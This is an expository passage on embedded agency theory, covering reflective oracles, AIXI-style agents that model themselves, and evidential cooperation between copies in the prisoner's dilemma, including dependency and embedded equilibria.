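*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein, 2016) used these oracles to give the first solution for a rich class of policies. Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, explicitly define the class as all policies that a program that can toss coins can compute with access to a fixed reflective oracle.

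Some of these programs may never stop, so the oracle has to divide the missing probability between the outputs 0 and 1. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle picks some number $q$ between 0.3 and 0.5 and answers every query as if the program output 1 with probability $q$. Another program can estimate $q$ by binary search, querying the oracle about 1/2, then about 1/4 or 3/4. Ten queries narrow $q$ down to an interval about 0.001 wide, but no finite number of queries reveals it exactly.

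The class contains every computable policy. It also contains a mixture over itself: a policy that, for each member of the class, gives every sequence of actions at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the member gives it. Constructing this mixture is difficult because the weights in a universal mixture may add up to less than one, and a program may only be able to approximate them from below. Wyeth and colleagues solve this with a program that reads its own description and queries the oracle for its own completed probabilities, as though the oracle had already completed them.

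Most importantly, the class contains a best response to any beliefs that a program can estimate with the oracle. The program that computes this response first estimates the value of each action. It then chooses among them with a query like $(E, 1/2)$ above, because estimates alone can't settle an exact tie.

The diagonal argument now fails in matching pennies. Player 1 can still ask the oracle what player 2 will do and try to match it. But when player 2 is indifferent, the oracle picks player 2's action at random, and player 1's query gets a separate random answer. Player 1 can learn that the probability of heads is 0.5, but not which side player 2 will play.

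Wyeth and colleagues also explain why two earlier impossibility results do not apply to the class. John Nachbar's theorems assume, among other things, that for every random policy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic policy that only takes actions to which the random policy gives a reasonable probability. The class violates this assumption because one of its members queries the oracle, at step $t$, about what the $t$-th program on a list of all programs would do, and then does the opposite. Every deterministic policy in the class therefore differs from that member at some step.

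Dean Foster and Peyton Young added a small random real number to each player's rewards. Exact ties then have probability zero, so players who randomise only in ties never randomise, and they fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class doesn't allow rewards perturbed by arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle can adjust the completed probabilities until two values are exactly equal. The reply is sound, but it shows that the solution is delicate, because the agents have to randomise, do so only when their values are exactly tied, and depend on the oracle to create those ties.

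### From 2016 to 2025

The 2016 paper focused on players who don't know the game and use Thompson sampling, in which a player draws one hypothesis at random according to its weight and follows that hypothesis's best policy for some number of steps. The paper suggested that ordinary Bayesian players could also satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions, but it did not prove this or construct the class of policies this would require. Wyeth and colleagues prove it and construct the class. They also drop the 2016 claim that each player must know that the others are Bayesian, and they extend the oracles from single bits to arbitrary sets of actions and percepts.

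A second result from 2016 is that some reflective oracles are limit-computable. This was surprising because the original existence proof gives no way to find an oracle. The construction uses partial oracles that answer only the first $k$ queries, with probabilities that are multiples of $2^{-k}$, and lets $k$ grow. With such an oracle, a version of AIXI that considers every environment computable with the oracle is itself limit-computable. This agent needs no tolerance $\varepsilon$, because the oracle resolves ties. Wyeth and Hutter regard it as an excellent and perhaps underappreciated model of embeddedness.

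Self-AIXI, which maximises over its next action and predicts its later ones, gets a consistent self-model in the same way, as a mixture over the class of policies. A program with the oracle can estimate the value of each action under that self-model and pick the best one, so Self-AIXI's own policy is in the class and the self-model gives it positive weight. If environments share the oracle with policies, the agent's beliefs can also contain a grain of truth about worlds with other agents like it, meaning that they give the true world positive weight.

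This provides one of the assumptions in the convergence proof for Self-AIXI, but not the condition on actions that the agent avoids. Meulemans and colleagues have since proved that the condition can fail. For any fixed number $k$ of planning steps, they construct a computable environment in which a $k$-step planner with a universal prior never comes to do as well as it could according to its own beliefs, even though it has a grain of truth. They also choose the programming language used to measure simplicity in the prior, so the proof doesn't show that every universal prior fails. The result covers Self-AIXI, where $k = 1$, and disproves the conjecture that only exotic classes of hypotheses cause the problem. Agents that consider every computable world can therefore fail in the same way as the professor who never accepts a review. Meulemans and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the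 number of planning steps grow without limit.

### The reflective universal inductor

Meulemans and colleagues dislike one feature of reflective oracles. When a program might never stop, the oracle assigns the missing probability as it likes, and these arbitrary amounts end up in the agent's predictions. (They add that this does little harm if the real world is computable.) Their alternative is an oracle that answers questions about the agent's beliefs directly. A query has the form $(b, p, h)$ and asks whether

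$$\rho(b \mid h) > p,$$

where $b$ is the next bit of the history and $\rho$ is a universal mixture over programs that can consult this same oracle. As before, the oracle may answer at random if the two sides are equal. Meulemans and colleagues call $\rho$ a reflective universal inductor and prove that one exists for every lower semicomputable prior that gives each program positive weight.

A program that outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever now contributes exactly 0.3 times its weight to the probability of 1 and 0.5 times its weight to the probability of 0. The remaining 0.2 contributes nothing.

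In return, every program has to fix a limit on its oracle calls for each output bit before making the first call. The existence proof uses this restriction, and a simple case suggests why it might be necessary. A program that repeats a query until it gets a 0 will certainly stop if 0 has any positive probability, and never stop otherwise. A tiny change in the oracle's answers could therefore change the program's output completely. A reflective oracle can avoid such a jump by assigning the missing probability, but the inductor isn't allowed to.

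Calculating exact values may take infinitely many calls, so an agent in this framework can't do it under the limit. It can plan $k$ steps ahead to within $\varepsilon$ of the best value. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the worlds the inductor considers include those containing such agents, even if $k$ grows and $\varepsilon$ shrinks over time. All the agents have to share one prior, whereas a single reflective oracle can serve agents with different priors.

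### Wyeth's action-evidential agent

The agent in Cole Wyeth's *Unbounded Embedded Agency* applies the decision rule almost literally to a mixture of this general kind. Its beliefs are a universal mixture over whole histories, generated by programs with a reflective oracle. The mixture predicts everything after the next action, including the agent's own later actions.

The agent differs from Joint AIXI in its oracle and its planning. The oracle lets the agent's hypotheses describe its own policy, so its actions no longer come from outside its beliefs. Unlike Self-AIXI, it has a single belief about itself and the world. In Meulemans and colleagues' terms, it is an embedded AIXI that plans one step ahead, and their counterexample applies to it. They note that Wyeth pointed out the corresponding failure of Self-AIXI at about the same time, though without a rigorous proof.

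| Agent | What its hypotheses describe | Steps it plans | Can its hypotheses include its own policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Environments | All | No |
| Joint AIXI | Whole histories | All | No guarantee |
| Self-AIXI with a reflective oracle | Policies and environments, separately | One | Yes |
| Wyeth's agent | Whole histories | One | Yes |
| Embedded AIXI with a reflective oracle | Whole histories | Any number, or all | Yes |
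| Embedded AIXI with the universal inductor | Whole histories | A finite number, approximately | Yes |

The last four agents meet the conditions of the theorems on prediction, but they can still be wrong about actions they never take unless they plan further ahead.

### Which fixed point

No program can compute what any of these agents would do. At best, a program can print guesses that eventually stop changing, with no sign of when they have. Wyeth and Hutter also consider it a serious limitation that an agent with unlimited computing power has no clear way to represent improvements to its own reasoning.

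The other difficulty is that there are many reflective oracles. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program is more likely than not to output 1, then outputs the oracle's answer. If the oracle always answers 1, the program always outputs 1, so the answer is right. Always answering 0 is right for the same reason, and the rules also allow the oracle to answer by flipping a fair coin.

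The same freedom can determine what an agent does. The agent with the growing prize and the two-step horizon had two consistent deterministic policies, one collecting at odd steps and the other at even steps. It follows the first policy under one reflective oracle and the second under another. Under a third, it randomises at every step, with probabilities that keep it indifferent. Its utility function and its knowledge of the game are the same in all three cases. For games between several agents, Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for every Nash equilibrium there is an oracle that produces it.

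The oracle is even less constrained for programs that never stop. If a program only loops, the oracle alone determines the predictions attributed to it. Wyeth and colleagues observe that any probability distribution over sequences, however incomputable, is therefore computable with some reflective oracle, though no single oracle makes them all computable. It is also unclear whether a given prior has only one reflective universal inductor.

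Agents that model each other this way must all use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for separate people or machines. The assumption is more natural for a single agent that uses one oracle for its beliefs about itself and its surroundings. In that case, the convergence results should still hold if the real environment uses no oracle, provided it is among the environments the agent considers.

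## How the rule behaves against copies and similar agents

Reflective oracles let an agent form beliefs about other agents that are forming beliefs about it. If two such agents run the same program, each agent's own choice is evidence about what the other will choose. An agent that conditions on its next action takes this evidence into account, so it may cooperate in a game where standard theory prescribes defection.

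### The twin prisoner's dilemma

An agent plays a single round against an exact copy of itself. Each cooperates or defects without seeing the other's move. The agent's utilities are as follows, and the copy's are symmetric.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

Let $r$ be the probability that the twin makes the same move as the agent, whichever move that is. Then

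$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{cooperate}] = 3r, \qquad \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{defect}] = r + 5(1-r) = 5 - 4r.$$

Cooperating is better if $r$ is above 5/7, or about 0.71. An exact copy with a deterministic program has $r = 1$, so the agent compares 3 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, and cooperates.

The causal theorist objects with a dominance argument. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the twin cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the twin defects. The agent's move has no effect on the twin's, so the agent should defect. If the probability $p$ that the twin cooperates is the same whichever move the agent makes, cooperating is worth $3p$ and defecting is worth $1 + 4p$, which is larger for every $p$. David Lewis argued in 1979 that this prisoner's dilemma is Newcomb's problem, with the twin's move in place of the contents of the box.

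Evidential theorists reply that dominance arguments work only if the probabilities of the columns are the same in every row. Otherwise, the student with the exam could argue that she was better off not studying, whether she passed or failed. Causal theorists answer that studying causes passing, while the agent's move doesn't affect the twin. That is true, but the dominance argument needs the outcomes worth 5 and 0, and neither can happen against an exact copy. Two evidential twins get 3 each, and two causal twins get 1 each.

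As in the toxoplasmosis problem, the reply is weaker when $r$ comes from data about other players. Even if siblings make the same move in 80 per cent of recorded games, that figure may be wrong for siblings who choose by this rule.

### Why simple worlds contain copies

Some earlier work on cooperation between similar agents assumes they can read each other's programs, or gives them a similarity score. Meulemans and colleagues instead derive the correlation between agents from the embedded agent's prior over whole worlds, which include the other players. They expect similar agents to be common, because agents can share an origin, as relatives share genes, or arrive separately at the same solution to a problem.

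A prior that favours short descriptions gives more weight to worlds with copies, because the description contains the shared program only once. Suppose the agent's program takes 100 bits to describe, and "the other player runs it too" takes another 5. The world with two copies then has a weight of about $2^{-105}$, compared with about $2^{-200}$ for a world in which the other player runs one particular unrelated 100-bit program.

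Meulemans and colleagues suggest that this saving is a reason to start with a high probability that the other player is a copy. That doesn't follow, because there can be up to $2^{100}$ unrelated programs of that length, and their worlds can have a total weight of up to $2^{-100}$. The odds that the other player is a copy might then be only 1 to 32, and they depend on the 5 bits, not on the length of the program.

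Repeated play can make up for low initial odds that the other agent is a copy. In an example from Meulemans and colleagues, two copies of an agent play many rounds but care only about the current one, so they gain nothing from a reputation. Suppose each starts with odds of 1 to 32 that the other is a copy, and at first thinks an unrelated program is equally likely to cooperate or defect in any round. The copies always make the same move, so every round doubles these odds.

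| Rounds played | Odds of a copy | $r$ | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 32 | 0.52 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 1 to 4 | 0.60 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1 to 2 | 0.67 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 1 to 1 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 2.0 |

They defect five times and cooperate in the sixth round.

The odds might stop rising before that, however, because an unrelated program that always defects would match the first five rounds too. Let $m$ be the prior probability that an unrelated program defects forever against an opponent that does the same. With payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1 in place of 3, 0, 5 and 1, Meulemans and colleagues show that the twins eventually cooperate if the initial odds of a copy are greater than $m$, and otherwise defect forever. At odds of 1 to 32, they therefore cooperate only if $m$ is below 1/32. But the preference for simplicity that makes copies more probable also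 favors opponents against which cooperation fails, and "always defect" is about as simple as a program can be. If it takes 4 bits, $m$ is at least 1/16, so the twins never cooperate.

### Measuring similarity

Write $w(\pi, \nu)$ for the agent's prior weight on the world in which it has policy $\pi$ and its environment, including any other agents, is $\nu$. Write $w(\pi)$ and $w(\nu)$ for the total weights of all worlds with that policy and all worlds with that environment. Meulemans and colleagues define the degree of similarity as

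$$S(\pi, \nu) = \log_2 \frac{w(\pi, \nu)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}.$$

This is zero if the agent treats policy and environment as independent, and positive if each makes the other more probable. Its average over all worlds is the mutual information between policy and environment, a standard measure of how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

After five rounds, with even odds that the other player is a copy, both players cooperate on the next move with probability 3/8, and each cooperates with probability 1/2. For that move alone, $S$ is therefore $\log_2 1.5$, or about 0.58 bits, when both cooperate. When their moves differ, it is −1 bit. The average over all pairs of moves is about 0.19 bits, which is enough for cooperation with these payoffs. However, the average is one bit both against an exact copy and against a player that always does the opposite. The agent should cooperate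 with the copy but defect against the other player, which would earn it 5.

If an agent's beliefs include the connection between its policy and its environment, the usual upper limit on its total prediction error in a given world is exactly $S$ bits lower than if it treats the two as independent. The limit is higher in worlds where $S$ is negative. Averaged over the agent's own prior, including the connection never makes predictions worse. Meulemans and colleagues add that two priors can have very different values of $S$ and still make identical predictions. The decision rule uses only the predictions, so a large $S$ in some worlds need not change what the agent does.

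They also prove that a universal simplicity prior always contains such connections. For any programming language used to measure simplicity and any number, some policy and environment have a similarity $S$ above that number. $S$ is roughly the number of bits saved by describing the two together, or $100 + 100 - 105 = 95$ for the two copies above, give or take a constant. The proof constructs a policy and an environment around the same subroutine, and a more general theorem covers other programs that share a part recoverable from their behaviour. These results show that large similarities exist, but not that an agent will give them enough weight to cooperate.

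### Equilibria for agents that learn from their own moves

A set of policies is a Nash equilibrium if no player can do better by changing only its own policy. Spohn and Radzvilas point out in *Dependency Equilibria Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems* that this concept assumes the players' choices are causally independent, and that game theorists have taken causal independence to mean that no player's choice is evidence about another's. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

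Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a choosing agent has no probabilities for its options, but he later proposed an equilibrium that depends on such probabilities. His *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* (2003) allows the players' moves to be correlated. In a dependency equilibrium, every move that a player might make has the highest expected utility given that the player makes it. For example, suppose each player cooperates half the time and their moves match with probability 5/7. Both moves then have an expected utility of 15/7, so this is a dependency equilibrium. Mutual cooperation is another, and it is the best one for both players.

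This differs from a correlated equilibrium, in which a device sends each player a private recommendation. A player who considers ignoring the recommendation still expects the other player to follow theirs, so defection remains the better move.

Meulemans and colleagues define two equilibria for agents that choose by conditioning on their own actions. A **subjective embedded equilibrium** consists of a policy and a set of beliefs for each player, and has two conditions:

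1. Each player's policy is optimal according to that player's own beliefs, including what its own moves tell it about the others.
2. Each player's beliefs give every course of play its true probability.

In the approximate version, the probabilities in the second condition may be off by up to $\varepsilon$. The exact version also needs values for moves of probability zero. Each player computes these from its own trembles, which give such moves small positive probabilities, by taking the limit as those probabilities go to zero. For the twins, suppose both cooperate with probability $1-\delta$ and both defect with probability $\delta$, where $\delta$ goes to zero. Each twin then defects only when the other does, so defecting is worth 1 and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

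An **embedded equilibrium** replaces the players' private views about untried moves with a single distribution $q$ that they all know. It describes how the players' policies are related, for instance because a designer gave them the same program. If $\mu$ is the true distribution over a player's histories, that player predicts with

$$\begin{cases} \mu(e \mid h, a) & \text{if } \mu(ha) > 0, \\ q(e \mid h, a) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

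and its policy must be optimal under these predictions.

| Equilibrium | How a player evaluates a move it never makes | Is mutual cooperation possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | The others' policies stay the same | No |
| Dependency | By a limit of joint probabilities for all players | Yes |
| Subjective embedded | By its own beliefs | Yes |
| Embedded | By the shared distribution $q$ | Yes, if $q$ makes the players similar enough |

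Mutual defection also satisfies all four definitions, given suitable beliefs or a suitable $q$. But if $q$ describes near-perfect twins, mutual defection is not an embedded equilibrium, because each twin would expect a payoff of 3 from cooperating and only 1 from defecting.

### What learning guarantees

Meulemans and colleagues prove that learning agents approach a subjective embedded equilibrium under these assumptions:

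- The game repeats for ever, and all players see every past move and know their own payoffs.
- Each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth and give every possible history a positive probability.
- Each player plans optimally according to its own beliefs.

Then for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a time after which, with probability greater than $1-\varepsilon$, the players' policies and beliefs for the rest of the game form an $\varepsilon$-approximate subjective embedded equilibrium.

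The optimality condition holds from the first round, because the players always choose the best action given their beliefs. They only need to learn to predict the play, which the general theorem on Bayesian prediction already ensures. The result therefore doesn't determine which equilibrium they reach. In the example with twins, they approach an equilibrium whether they end up cooperating or defecting forever.

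A dualistic agent can also learn to cooperate with its twin if its hypotheses let the environment respond to its current move. Meulemans and colleagues describe one that gives some weight to the hypothesis that the environment copies its move. After enough rounds in which both players make the same move, it believes that cooperating causes the other player to cooperate. The belief is false, but the agent starts cooperating under the same condition on its prior as the embedded agent does, and an observer who saw only the moves couldn't tell the two agents apart.

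### When a twin is nearly certain to cooperate

After a long run of cooperation, each twin is almost sure it will cooperate again, so cooperating tells it almost nothing new. But to choose, it must also estimate the value of defecting, which depends on the best explanation for a defection.

Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.8 to the other player being a copy, and expects an unrelated player to cooperate. If the agent defects, the other player also defects with a probability of about 0.8, so defecting is worth $5 - 4 \times 0.8 = 1.8$, compared with 3 for cooperating. That conditional probability is nearly the same whether the agent's probability of defecting is one in a hundred or one in a million, because it is the probability that both defect divided by the probability that the agent defects, and the two shrink together.

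The result changes if the twins sometimes make the wrong move by accident. Suppose both are certain that they are copies, and each makes such a mistake in one round out of a thousand, independently of the other. If an agent defects, either the shared program chose to defect, in which case the twin almost certainly defects too, or the agent made a mistake, in which case the twin almost certainly cooperates.

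| Probability that the program chooses to defect | Probability that the twin defects if the agent does | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.91 | 1.4 |
| 0.1% | 0.50 | 3.0 |
| 0.01% | 0.09 | 4.6 |

Cooperating is worth about 3 in every row. As the twins learn that their program cooperates, they move down the table, since the rate of slips stays the same. Eventually each twin expects the other to cooperate even if it defects itself, so both defect. The better they know their program, the less one twin's move reveals about the other's, and once they know the policy fully, it reveals nothing. The example from Meulemans and colleagues avoids this because its policies are deterministic and nobody slips. One mismatched round there would reduce the probability that the other player is a copy to zero, and both players would go back to defecting.

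### Beliefs about moves nobody makes

In one round of the prisoner's dilemma, an exact subjective embedded equilibrium can't contain a player who sometimes cooperates and sometimes defects. Such a player's beliefs about both moves would have to be true, and the players choose independently once their policies are fixed. The other player would therefore be equally likely to cooperate whichever move the first player made, so defecting would be better. A player who cooperates in such an equilibrium must therefore do so with probability 1, and it cooperates because of what it believes would happen if it defected, which it never does.

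Let $d$ be the probability, according to that belief, that the other player would defect if the agent did. Defecting is worth $5 - 4d$, so cooperation is stable if $d$ is at least 1/2. Players with $d = 1$ and players with $d = 0.5$ both observe endless cooperation, so further play doesn't correct $d$, which comes from their priors and whatever they learned before they settled into cooperation.

For this reason, converging to a subjective embedded equilibrium is weaker than converging to an embedded one. Meulemans and colleagues prove that every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective one, but that some subjective ones produce behaviour that no embedded equilibrium can. For example, suppose two players each choose red, green or blue, and get 1 each if both choose red. A player who chooses green or blue gets 3, except that the first player gets 0 if both choose green or both choose blue,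 and the second gets 0 if one chooses green and the other blue.

Both players stay on red if the first thinks that leaving would produce a match with probability at least 2/3 and the second thinks it would produce a mismatch with probability at least 2/3. Since neither ever leaves red, they never find out whether they are right. No single $q$ can support both beliefs, because the first requires cases where both leave red for the same colour to outnumber cases where they leave for different colours, and the second requires the opposite.

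Dualistic players don't have this problem in repeated games with known payoffs. Kalai and Lehrer showed in 1993 that whenever such players are in the subjective version of a Nash equilibrium, some ordinary Nash equilibrium produces the same play. For embedded players, Meulemans and colleagues prove convergence to behaviour close to an approximate embedded equilibrium only when all players have identical mixtures. A common prior can then take the place of $q$. A shared prior is a reasonable assumption for copies but hard to justify for agents that are merely similar. Even then, $q$ is an assumption about what untried moves would reveal, so Meulemans and colleagues call the embedded equilibrium a "common knowledge" concept rather than an objective one.

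If the players also have to learn their payoffs, the subjective concept excludes almost nothing. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies in any environment is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs. Each player only has to believe that any departure from its policy would be disastrous. The same is true of the subjective Nash equilibrium, so the problem isn't unique to evidential reasoning. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) shows that agents with learned predictive models are in a subjective embedded equilibrium if the models predict their joint behaviour perfectly, but their beliefs about actions of probability zero may still be wrong.

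Meulemans and colleagues recommend exploration to correct such beliefs. If twins explore using separate sources of random numbers, defection will look profitable, as it did against the imitator that couldn't predict exploratory moves. If they share a source, they will defect together and each receive 1, which is evidence for cooperating.
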